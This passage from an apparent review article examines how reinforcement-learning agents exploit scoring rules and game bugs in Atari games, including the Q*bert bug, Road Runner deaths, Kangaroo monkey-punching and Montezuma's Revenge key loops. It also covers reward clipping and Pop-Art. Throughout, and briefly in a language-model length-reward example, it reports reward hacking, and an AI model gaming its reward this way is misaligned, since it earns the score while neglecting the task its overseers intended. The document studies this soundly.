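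The average Pitfall scores that Bellemare and colleagues report fit this account. After 200 million frames, the policy-gradient method A3C scored about −9, the same method with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens scored about −156, and a deep Q-network scored about −84. An agent that never moved would have outscored all three. The bonus rewarded the agent for moving around, so a lower score would be expected if moving mostly meant hitting things. However, a score of −9 does not show whether the agent stood still or ran and was lucky.

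In Tennis, these agents do not seem to have relied on inaction. The two versions of A3C averaged about −12 and −20, and the deep Q-network −13, so all three were playing points and losing them instead of finishing with zero, which would have been a better score.

Negative rewards make doing nothing attractive when losses are near and gains are far away, but they do not always lead to inaction. In Private Eye, a detective game that also takes points away, the agent in the checkpoint experiment started from positions that humans had reached, often close to rewards. It learned to collect most nearby rewards while dodging fast objects that would have lost it points.

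Agents cannot farm points in Skiing, because the player loses points for every moment on the slope. Delfosse and colleagues found that neural-network agents and their own unguided agents still did worse than random play. The reward for passing between the flags comes only at the end of the run, too late for the agents to connect it with their steering. After the researchers added rewards for approaching the flags and for speed, their own agents reached human scores.

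### Camping in NetHack and games built to mislead

The agents that stayed on the early levels in the 2021 NetHack competition resemble the Kangaroo agents that punch monkeys for points. Dharna and colleagues explain that the organisers could not reward only the real objective, returning to the surface with the amulet, because it happens too rarely to give agents a usable learning signal. Agents therefore commonly train on the game's score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon.

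The same rule about giving up lives has the opposite result in NetHack, where a character has only one life and deeper levels are more dangerous. Going down earns points but risks everything the character could still earn on the levels above, so an agent that fights poorly may maximise its score by staying where it is. This made the NetHack agent timid, whereas the Road Runner agent was reckless because it lost little by dying, and neither got far into its game.

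*Deceptive Games*, a 2018 paper by Damien Anderson, Matthew Stephenson and colleagues, tested existing game-playing programs on small games deliberately designed with such traps. Every program failed on several kinds of deception, but their weaknesses differed. The best policy in these games still earns the highest score, but smaller, earlier rewards lead agents away from it, which matches Saunders and colleagues' description of Road Runner. Better learning algorithms would solve this problem, but not the problem of games in which ignoring the objective earns the highest possible score.

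### Is farming just good play?

One could argue that these agents followed the rules. The designers of Kangaroo chose to give points for monkeys, and dying at the right moment in Road Runner takes some precision. Bellemare and colleagues partly agree, describing score exploits as "optimal from an ALE perspective but uninteresting to humans". As in CoastRunners, farming can also count as a success for the learning algorithm.

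In several of these cases, though, farming scored poorly, so it was not especially skilled play even when judged by points. In Kangaroo, PPO reached 26% of the human baseline, while an agent that climbed reached 474%. The Road Runner agent replayed Level 1 because it was bad at Level 2.

The defence also fails when researchers use the score to compare agents with people. Human players trying to escape the coyote don't look for the best moment to be caught, so a score ratio of 654% compares two different activities.

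This applies best to the 2026 Kangaroo result, in which the agent with the highest return in game points made few rescues. Shindo and colleagues noticed the neglected rescues only because they also counted them.

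## How does rescaling or clipping the score change the way an agent plays?

Atari agents rarely learn from the game's raw points. Researchers usually shrink or clip large rewards first, and they almost always discount later ones. Both steps make learning easier, but they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. An agent may then neglect the aim of a game even when its scoring rule is sound.

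### Why raw scores are hard to learn from

No reward in Pong is larger than 1 point, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The usual learning rules change a network's weights in proportion to the error in its prediction, and errors grow with the size of the rewards. A learning rate that works in Pong is therefore likely to be far too high for Ms. Pac-Man, and one low enough for Ms. Pac-Man would make the agent learn Pong very slowly. The problem is worst in the network's lower layers, where updates quadruple when the values to be predicted double, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016).

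The same researchers measured the typical size of the gradients, which determine the weight changes, in 57 Atari games. With raw rewards, this size differed between games by a factor of more than a million, even after they left out the most extreme 5%, so no single learning rate suits them all.

Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for every game, so during training they replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1, a method called reward clipping. They still tested the agents on the real score. The 2015 version of the deep Q-network limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers. Mnih and colleagues warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that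 rewards of 1 and 1,000 may come from very different situations in the game, but clipping makes them look identical to the agent.

### Pellets and ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, but can briefly eat them after swallowing a power pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that an ordinary pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 to 1,600.

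Suppose an agent has time either to eat ten pellets, worth 25 points each, or to catch a 1,600-point ghost. The pellets total 250 points, so the ghost is the better choice. Clipping reduces each reward to 1, which makes the pellets worth 10 in total and the ghost 1, so the agent should eat the pellets instead. Ignoring discounting, two pellets are enough to outweigh the ghost after clipping, compared with more than 64 under the real score.

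In a game without penalties, clipping thus makes the agent maximise how often it scores rather than how many points it earns. This is harmless in Pong, where all rewards are already +1 or −1. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where clipping would make knocking down one pin as good as knocking down all ten. In Private Eye, some actions earn 10 points and others 25,000, and *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* attributes many of its human player's wins over a deep Q-network to clipping.

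Clipping can also give a serious mistake the same penalty as a minor one. In Space Fortress, a shooting game, the penalty is 100 points for losing the ship and 2 for firing a missile, but clipping changed both to −1. *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) reports that the agent learned the game only after the researchers reduced the missile penalty to 0.05.

When researchers clip the score, they can create an exploit that the game does not contain. In the invented boat race used earlier to explain CoastRunners, all the points for racing arrive at the finish, and each circuit of the lagoon hits three targets. With clipping, finishing is worth 1 point and each circuit is worth 3, so the boat should keep circling even if the designer raises the finishing bonus to a million points. An agent trained with clipping in Kangaroo faces a similar choice, since punching one monkey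 is worth as much as any single bonus for reaching the joey.

### Pop-Art and the return of the real points

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to let an agent learn from unclipped rewards. The method leaves the rewards alone and rescales the learning targets, the returns that the network has to predict. For each new target Y, it updates a running average μ and a running spread σ:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

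ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

Here ν is the running average of the squared targets, and β sets how quickly the averages follow new data. The network learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ, which stays in a moderate range in every game. With β = 0.0001, for example, the rescaled target always stays between −100 and 100, however many points the agent suddenly earns.

Changing μ and σ would normally alter every prediction the network makes, including correct ones. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights w and the bias b of the last layer at the same moment:

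w_new = (σ/σ_new)·w

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". If the scale σ rises from 10 to 100 while the shift μ stays at zero, the last layer's weights and bias shrink to a tenth of their previous values, so the predictions in points stay the same.

The researchers trained the same algorithm, Double DQN, once with clipping and once with Pop-Art and unclipped rewards. The Pop-Art agent was at least as good in 32 of 57 games. On the human-normalised scale, the median difference was only +0.4% but the mean was +34%, so a few very large gains account for most of the average. These are some of the raw scores:

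| Game | Clipped rewards | Unclipped, with Pop-Art | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Bowling | 68 | 102 | 161 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |
| Skiing | −9,022 | −13,585 | −4,337 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts, which the clipped agent valued no more than pellets. (Agents that *Back to Basics* (2018) trained with an evolution strategy and unclipped rewards also went after the most valuable targets in Space Invaders and Alien.) In Time Pilot, an aerial shooting game, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot down the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer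 and earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspect that the discount factor explains this result. At γ = 0.99, both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds, so the Pop-Art agent, which learned from the mothership's full value, shot it down without regard to what came later.

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues later found the opposite in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Using A2C, a policy-gradient method, they found that clipping beat Pop-Art overall. Raw rewards did very poorly, even though the optimiser adapted its step sizes. They conclude that clipping must do more than reduce large rewards, and that scoring often is a good aim in many Atari games. Neither method is better in every case, and the choice of learning algorithm seems to matter as much as the choice of game.

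Both studies found large gains from Pop-Art in Centipede, where Hessel and colleagues report that their clipped agent got stuck in poor policies. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that losing a life in Centipede sets off a stream of small rewards. This may partly explain the result. Hessel and colleagues did not end training episodes at lost lives, so after clipping, each of these small rewards counted as much as the most valuable target. This would give the agent a reason to die, as in Road Runner, but Hessel and colleagues do not describe what the stuck agent did.

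Pop-Art does not always help when rewards are very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on Catch, a toy game. When all the rewards were multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002, while A2C with Pop-Art scored 0.996, close to what both achieved with normal rewards. When the rewards were divided by 1,000, both versions stayed near the level of random play.

### Compressing rewards or compressing values

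Other methods shrink large values without clipping them. Their effect on play depends on whether they compress each reward or only the network's prediction of the total reward.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* compresses each reward r with a logarithm:

r′ = sign(r) · ln(1 + |r|)

Taking the logarithm of each reward in Private Eye turns 25,000 points into 10.1 and 10 points into 2.4, so the larger reward still counts for more. But the agent now maximises the sum of these logarithms, and one large reward loses far more of its value than many small ones do. In Ms. Pac-Man, a 1,600-point ghost becomes 7.4 and a pellet 3.3, so three pellets outweigh the ghost.

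Pohlen and colleagues compress the predicted values instead. They use the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz, with ε = 0.01

The network predicts h of the return. To build a learning target, the algorithm converts the prediction for the next state back into points, multiplies it by γ, adds the real reward and compresses the result again:

target = h(r + γ · h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

Here Q(s′, a′) is the network's compressed prediction for the best action a′ in the next state s′. The formula is called the transformed Bellman operator, after the Bellman equation used in ordinary value learning. It adds rewards in points before compressing the total, so ten pellets still add up to 250, which h turns into 17.3, and the ghost becomes 55.0. Because h always gives a larger total a larger compressed value, the agent ranks the two options correctly.

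Pohlen and colleagues proved that their method keeps the same best policy if the game contains no chance. In games with chance, averaging compressed scores can favor a different action than averaging the raw scores. Suppose one action earns 100 points for certain, and another earns 220 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 110 points, but under the compression function h, the certain 100 points become 10.0 and the gamble averages 8.0, so the agent would choose the safe action. For games with chance, their proof that learning settles on stable values covers only discount factors below about 0.02, and they used 0.999.

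An Atari console is deterministic, but the currently recommended version of the ALE adds randomness through sticky actions, so the guarantee does not cover it. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) repair the method by averaging out randomness on the ordinary scale before compressing values with a logarithm. They prove that their method converges to the correct values even in random environments.

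DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, uses another logarithm:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x) · (exp(|x|) − 1)

Symlog uses the same formula as logarithmic rewards, but DreamerV3 still adds up real points. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the agent and later appeared in *Nature*, the network learns to predict the symlog of a reward or return, and symexp converts the prediction back into ordinary units. A network trained only on the squared error of symlog values would still undervalue gambles, putting the one above at about 14 points instead of 110. DreamerV3 can avoid this by having the network assign probabilities to a range of possible values and averaging those values in ordinary units.

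The simplest way to rescale rewards without changing the objective is to multiply every reward in a game by the same positive number. *ARROW* (2026) does this with factors from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. This multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same, whether or not the game involves chance. However, finding the factor requires training an agent on each game first.

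The table applies each method to the choice in Ms. Pac-Man, without discounting. The last column assumes that the network learns to predict accurately.

| Method | 1,600-point ghost | Ten pellets | Same best policy as with raw points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 1 | 10 | Not in general |
| Logarithmic rewards | 7.4 | 32.6 | Not in general |
| Fixed factor, here 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.25 | Yes |
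| Pop-Art | (1,600 − μ)/σ | (250 − μ)/σ | Yes |
| h applied to values | 55.0 | 17.3 | Yes if the game has no chance |
| symlog applied to values | 7.4 | 5.5 | Yes if the game has no chance, or if averaging is in points |

Pohlen and colleagues' agent did significantly worse on six test games without the transformed operator, and replacing the operator with Pop-Art also lowered performance. Their full agent scored 216 in Bowling, above the human baseline of 161, but it had also learned from human demonstrations, so the score can't be attributed to the operator alone.

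### How discounting distorts Skiing

Even with unclipped points, training on discounted rewards can lower an agent's undiscounted score. Van Seijen and colleagues call this loss the metric gap. It usually comes from a preference for quick points, but a lower discount factor, which strengthens that preference, can also raise the score. In one of their small tasks, an agent had 12 steps to collect a large reward and a small one. With a high discount factor, it went for the large reward first, which made its route longer, and ran out of time before reaching the small one. With a low discount factor, it picked up the small reward on the way to the large one and got both.

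Skiing is an extreme case of the more common problem. The player loses points for time on the slope, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty that the game applies only at the end.

For simplicity, suppose that the agent loses one point for each hundredth of a second, so the five-second penalty for a missed gate is 500 points, and that it makes 15 decisions a second. Each step then loses it about 6.7 points. On a 40-second run at γ = 0.99, the penalty for missing a gate at the start comes 600 steps later and is discounted to about 1.2 points, which is less than the agent would lose by slowing down by even one step to pass through the gate.

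After missing some gates, the agent can do better still by not finishing. If the penalties waiting at the end come to P points, one more step on the slope costs 6.7 points but reduces the discounted penalty by a share of 1 − γ. Waiting pays when

(1 − γ) · P > 6.7

At γ = 0.99, two missed gates are enough to make putting off the finish worthwhile. It takes 14 at 0.999 and 67 at 0.9998. Missing 67 gates loses more than 33,000 points, about twice what random play loses in a whole run. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) also points out that a low discount factor rewards delaying the final penalty.

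Clipping changes the best policy again. Each step now gives a reward of −1, and the final penalty is also −1 however many gates the agent has missed, so the best plan is to race straight down and ignore the gates. This may explain why the clipped agent scored better in the Pop-Art experiment (−9,022, compared with −13,585 for the unclipped agent), although the scores alone do not show whether the unclipped agent was stalling.

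*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls the standard reward in Skiing malformed. That criticism seems unfair, because time plus penalties is a sensible way to score a slalom. The distortion comes from how researchers train the agent.

Hessel and colleagues found that A2C performed very poorly without discounting in most games, though it beat some of the best agents of the time in Bowling. One reason is that successive screens look alike and have almost the same value when the discount factor γ is close to 1. Raising the predicted value of one screen also raises it for the next, which raises the learning target, so the predictions can keep growing. Pohlen and colleagues were able to use γ = 0.999 by penalising updates that change the prediction for the next screen. Without this penalty, their agent learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed.

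*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. The agent trained a family of 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. A separate algorithm chose among them by their undiscounted scores, which determined how far ahead the agent looked. The best run needed 43.5 billion steps to reach human level in Skiing. An agent in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) needed less than 1.5 billion. It learned which earlier moments predicted the final penalty and received its reward at those moments, instead of waiting until the end of the run for the penalty for a missed gate.

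### What agents do in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one method of rescaling rewards. DreamerV3 is still a common reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as strong on Atari and credits symlog targets with helping to stabilise its training. ARROW borrows other parts of DreamerV3 but scales rewards by fixed factors, because its single agent learns several games and otherwise did worse on those with small rewards.

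Clipping is also still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on rewards of −1, 0 and +1 and reports the raw game score. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) states that it does not clip rewards during play, but it stores only their sign for training, which has the same effect. Both train agents to score often, although the benchmark measures total points.

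## How did an evolution strategy score close to a million points in Q*bert?

An evolution strategy has little need to clip or rescale rewards, because it can rank whole episodes by score and ignore how far apart the scores are. In *Back to Basics*, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg used such a method on eight Atari games in 2018. One of their agents found a bug in Q*bert and used it to score close to a million points in a single play.

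In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour by landing on them, and completes the level by changing them all. An enemy called Coily chases the player. Pixelated Arcade's *Q\*bert* page lists 25 points for turning a cube to its final colour and 500 for luring Coily off the pyramid, the same as for 20 cubes.

### Keeping the best 50 of 798

The Freiburg researchers wanted to know whether a very simple evolution strategy, of a kind that dates from the 1970s, could match the more elaborate one of Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI. Their network had about 1.7 million weights, written together as θ. Each round of training had three steps:

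1. As in OpenAI's method, let λ = 798 randomly perturbed copies of the network play one episode each.
2. Sort the copies by score, keep the best μ = 50 and discard the other 748.
3. Move the original weights by a weighted mean of the perturbations in those 50 copies.

In symbols, with σ as the size of the perturbations and εⱼ as the perturbation of the copy ranked j,

θ ← θ + σ · Σ wⱼεⱼ

wⱼ = (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln j) / Σᵢ (ln(μ + 0.5) − ln i)

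The best copy gets 8.2% of the total weight, the top ten together get about half, and the fiftieth gets 0.02%.

OpenAI's version uses the ranks of all the copies, tries each perturbation with both signs, and passes the result to a separate optimiser. The Freiburg version does none of this. The researchers tried values of μ from 10 to 400. The best value differed between games, but they used 50 for all of them.

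They trained on Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, with three runs per game. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors. One processor tested the current network while the other 399 ran two copies each, for a total of 798. The study labels these results "5 hours", the time that 800 processors would have needed.

Several design choices favoured long-term scoring. Episodes lasted up to 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes of play at four frames per decision, and continued after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. The researchers did not clip or discount rewards. The network always took the action with the highest output, so it added no randomness of its own. For the final evaluation, each trained network played 30 episodes, each beginning with up to 30 idle actions to vary the starting conditions.

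### Jumping off the pyramid with Coily

In one exploit, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until Coily was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, the agent scored the points, and the cycle began again.

The February 2018 preprint of *Back to Basics* said the agent could keep doing this because, although it lost a life each time, the kill earned enough points to gain another. The version published that July corrects this, saying that the game does not count the jump as a lost life because of a bug that players already knew about. The exploit therefore depends on a fault in the game program rather than on the scoring rule. It is also simpler than the deliberate deaths in Road Runner, which did use up lives.

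Atari Compendium, a catalogue of Atari secrets and bugs, credits Tom E. Swingle with the older discovery that a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind doesn't lose a life. The player can repeat this on the first pyramid until the score counter rolls over. The agent used a variant of the trick, jumping off the left side instead.

### The pyramid that never ends

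The other exploit was new to the researchers. The agent completed the first level in a particular sequence of moves and then kept jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the cubes started to blink and the agent rapidly gained points until the episode reached its time limit.

The researchers discovered both exploits by watching their agents play. They could have inferred from the score alone that something odd had happened on the blinking pyramid, but they could not have worked out what it was.

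Players were sceptical at first. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum, one player tried to move after completing the level, failed, and wondered whether the emulator was at fault. Within a month another player, gsampson35, had triggered the bug on a real console by copying the agent's moves, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then jumping. This rules out the emulator as the cause. *Back to Basics* also mentions a reproduction on the original console.

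According to Atari Compendium, a red Coily appears and the next round begins normally unless the player makes the right pause. After that pause, the player can stay on the glitched pyramid, move higher by jumping when the current cube is blue, or leave on a remaining disc and resume the ordinary game. When the player reaches the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear, and the round resets.

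The agent may not have been the first to trigger the bug. One player in the same thread remembered encountering it occasionally while tugging the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, always with Coily on the board, but had died each time before noticing any extra points. People offered such memories only after seeing the video, so they are weak evidence, though details of this one fit a later theory about the cause.

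### Has anyone found the fault in the code?

Nobody seems to have confirmed the cause. The most detailed attempt to explain it is a July 2020 post by a user called ChildOfCv, in an AtariAge thread that LS650 (2018) started. It begins with the layout of the console's memory, where the countdown for the level bonus sits at address $D0, directly after a list of horizontal positions for the objects on each row of the pyramid.

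Coily moves by stepping through numbered animation states that count down. At state 7 the program picks the next cube, and at state 0 it puts Coily there. When a level ends, the program sets the state to 32 to make Coily pause. If the program has already picked a cube by then, the countdown passes 7 a second time and the program picks again, so Coily moves two cubes at once.

The agent's sequence completed the level with the player's character on the bottom row and Coily just above. A double move would carry Coily to a nonexistent row below the pyramid. The program would then keep writing Coily's horizontal position into the next memory address, which holds the bonus countdown. The countdown would never reach zero, so the level would never end.

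This would explain why Coily vanishes and why the game keeps awarding a bonus, and it fits the player's memory of Coily always being on the board. But ChildOfCv called it "just theory" and had not yet reproduced the bug while looking at the memory. Someone with a saved game state could check it by watching address $D0 in an emulator.

The best-known comment on the bug came from Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade original. He told the BBC, in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but probably would not occur in the arcade version. Davis also said he did not know the port's code, which Pixelated Arcade credits to Dave Hampton, so Davis's remark is an informed guess about software he didn't write. The BBC article also repeated the preprint's mistaken account of the extra lives. It reported that no human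 was believed to have found either trick, but people had already found at least the jump with Coily.

### An average that no play came near

The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations over 30 test plays of Q*bert. The researchers sorted the three runs of each method by score, so a row may not follow the same run over time.

| Rank of run | Freiburg method, 1 hour | Freiburg method, 5 hours | OpenAI's method, 5 hours |
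|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

When scores cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that the mean may not be a typical score. The preprint reports that the best network failed to exploit the bug in 22 of its 30 plays, which explains the large spread. liorfuks published a copy of the code in *meta_pop*, with advice to rerun the policy until the bug appears. The network's weights were the same in every play and only the starting conditions differed, so a small difference in timing may have been enough for the network to miss the bug.

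If the eight successful plays all scored about the same, the mean and standard deviation imply that each scored roughly 970,000 to 980,000 points and that the others scored only a few thousand each. No play would then have scored near the mean of 263,242. The middle run, which scored a steady 16,673, would have outscored the record-breaking run in about three out of four games.

The mean estimates how many points the network would earn per play in the long run, but 30 plays are too few for a precise estimate. With eight successes in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 12% to 46%, which puts the long-run average between about 120,000 and 450,000 points. The mean also depends on the time limit, since a longer episode would have let points accumulate for longer. The success rate and the typical scores with and without the bug would describe the network better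 than any single average.

The spread also complicates the study's comparison of the two methods. The researchers paired the methods' runs by rank, best with best, and counted nine significant wins for their method, seven losses and eight ties. The first row of the table is one of the nine wins. But they tested significance with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the order of the scores rather than their averages. OpenAI's method scored 12,775 in every play, probably more than the Freiburg agent scored in most or all of its 22 failures. A significant result here therefore suggests that OpenAI's agent usually scored higher, even though its mean was far lower.

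### The other seven games

The best Space Invaders agent was trained on unclipped points and hit the mothership every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear and destroyed them as they arrived. It could not detect when the invincibility ran out, but all three Alien runs scored significantly more than their counterparts trained with OpenAI's method.

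In Seaquest and Enduro, most runs ended in similar poor strategies. The Seaquest agents dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. The three runs averaged 2,850, 1,203 and 947 points. The Enduro agents held the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever they hit a rival. The researchers think both strategies are easy to reach and score so much more than random play that they are hard for evolution to escape.

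In Breakout, the best agent cut a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, as good reinforcement learning agents do, but the same network lost quickly from other starting conditions. It averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158.

### Are evolution strategies more prone to such finds?

Evolutionary methods had found scoring loops in Atari games before. Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) reported endless loops in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*. Only a limit of 50,000 frames per episode kept the scores finite. In Kung-Fu Master, their best agent scored 99,800 points by sitting still and hitting whatever approached, beating the top human score they could find, 65,130.

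An evolution strategy explores by perturbing a network's parameters, which may help with exploits that need exact timing. A policy-gradient agent samples its actions, so it can choose a wrong one at any step. If it picked the right action 95% of the time, it would complete a sequence of 100 exact moves in about 0.6% of attempts. A perturbed network that always takes its top-rated action can play the whole sequence without these random errors.

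Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, saw this difference when they trained agents on the Atari games Centipede and Breakout with OpenAI's evolution strategy and with PPO. In both games, the evolved agents moved to one spot and stayed there, while the PPO agents moved around. The evolved agents did better than the PPO agents in Centipede but worse in Breakout. Milano and Nolfi argue that PPO cannot use such minimal strategies because its random actions keep disrupting them.

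The researchers also trained simulated walking robots with a bonus for staying upright. In two of the three tasks, the evolved robots stood still to collect the bonus, but they learned to walk when trained without it. PPO, by contrast, needed the bonus to learn to walk in those tasks.

In a language-model experiment, however, an evolution strategy was less prone to exploiting the reward than GRPO, a policy-gradient method. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained a model to give shorter answers, with a reward that depended only on length. With GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised it enough for departing from the original model. With the evolution strategy, it did not do this in any run, even without such a penalty. They suggest that an evolution strategy improves the average score of many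 perturbed networks, so an exploit that works only with one precise set of weights does little to raise that average.

That protection is probably weaker in the Freiburg algorithm, which discards failures. An exploit can survive selection there even if it fails most of the time. If 8 in every 30 copies triggered the bug, for example, about 213 of the 798 would succeed. The best 50 would all come from that group, and the 585 failures would not influence the next network.

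The Q*bert result alone cannot settle the question. The bug turned up in one of three runs, and the scores from three runs of OpenAI's evolution strategy show no sign of it. The researchers did not train a gradient-based agent under the same conditions, and published gradient-based results often come from agents with clipped rewards, discounting or episodes that end at each lost life, any of which could hide an exploit. Gradient-based agents have also found exploits of their own, such as the deaths in Road Runner. In Seaquest, PPO agents got stuck at the bottom of the sea, as the evolved ones did. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) treats the exploits of both kinds of agent as one problem, caused by an incomplete or incorrect objective.

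The evidence that the two families find different exploits is stronger than the evidence that one finds more than the other. To count exploits fairly, researchers would have to train both on the same games with the same rewards and time limits, over many runs, and then watch the agents play.

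## What bugs and loops have agents found in Montezuma's Revenge?

For years, Atari agents died too close to the start of Montezuma's Revenge to reach the bugs further in. From 2018 on, researchers built agents that could finish the first level, and some of them found ways to collect points without going any further.

### Keys, doors and a room full of jewels

Parker Brothers published the Atari 2600 version of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 1984, according to Atarimania. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through rooms with ladders, ropes and rolling skulls, and needs keys of the right colour to open locked doors. Each level ends in a treasure room full of jewels. Joe has only a few seconds to grab what he can before he falls through the floor into the next level, according to AtariProtos, a site about Atari prototypes. The collectors' site RF Generation lists jewels at 1,000 points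 each and 24 rooms before the treasure room.

Elsewhere in the game, points are rare. Garmulewicz, Michalewski and Miłoś (2018) note in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* that the only reward in the first room takes five manoeuvres, such as jumping a gap or going down a ladder, each lasting dozens of steps. An agent that begins with random actions almost never gets that far. An agent choosing at random between two options would make the right choice 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, and each further choice would double the number of attempts needed. Salimans and Chen (2018) found the same exponential growth in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* when they increased the number of states between rewards in a toy environment.

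*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard agents scored at most 2,500 points, even after up to 22 billion frames, and never finished the first level. Agents given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations did better, but the best averaged only about 11,500 points.

### How Go-Explore searches

Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber AI Labs, thought that such bonuses had two weaknesses. The bonus for a place shrinks with every visit, so an agent that leaves a promising area half explored may have no reason to go back. Agents also explore by mixing in random actions, which can throw them off course on the way to a distant place. Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached. It starts with the opening screen and repeats these steps:

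1. Choose a situation from the archive, with a preference for those it has rarely visited.
2. Return there by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. Explore by taking up to 100 random actions, each with a 95% chance of repeating the one before.
4. Shrink every screen along the way to 11 × 8 greyscale pixels. Screens that look the same after shrinking count as one situation, or cell.
5. Save each new cell with its score, the emulator state and the actions that led to it. If the search reaches a known cell with more points, or with the same points in fewer steps, the new path replaces the old one.

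Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, use a simple weight for step 1:

W = 1/√(C + 1)

Here C is the number of exploration rounds in which the search has seen the cell. A cell seen in 3 rounds is therefore ten times as likely to be chosen as one seen in 399.

This phase needs no neural network. It produces a list of button presses that works only if the game unfolds exactly the same way each time, so a second phase trains a network to cope with randomness. The second phase uses Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm, which starts the agent near the end of a recorded path and trains it until it scores at least as much from there as the recording did, whether or not it makes the same moves. The algorithm then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats the training until the agent can play from the beginning.

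Step 5 makes the search very good at finding bugs. A policy-gradient agent usually has to repeat a lucky accident many times before it learns to reproduce it reliably. Go-Explore saves the accident the first time it helps, along with the emulator state needed to continue from there.

### The key that comes back

Salimans and Chen trained their agent from a single human demonstration that scored 71,500 points, and the agent reached 74,500. According to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), Salimans and Chen also documented that the key in the first room reappears after a while. Some of the best agents in the 2026 experiments use this by moving back and forth between the first room and an adjacent one until the key returns, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. This sometimes lets them finish a level sooner, and Mhammedi and Cohan credit it for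 their highest scores.

Some lists of AI exploits describe the reappearing key as a flaw in the emulator. Mhammedi and Cohan call it a feature of the game, because certain levels require the first room's key several times. This is a good argument. If the key came back only in the emulator, nobody could get past those levels on an original console. Waiting near the first room on a real console to see whether the key returns would settle the question.

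In either case, an agent that waits for the key and then uses it to finish the level is still pursuing the game's objective, though in an odd way. The agent can score endless points from the key only if it can use the key repeatedly without moving on, and a bug in another room allows this.

### A score of 804,900

Garmulewicz and colleagues combined a policy-gradient method with imitation. At each update, their agent learned from its own play and from 256 moves sampled from recordings of 14 expert games. In the best-performing version, the algorithm made an expert's move more probable only if that move had led to more reward than the agent's network predicted. All the recordings came from the first level, but the trained agents could continue into the second.

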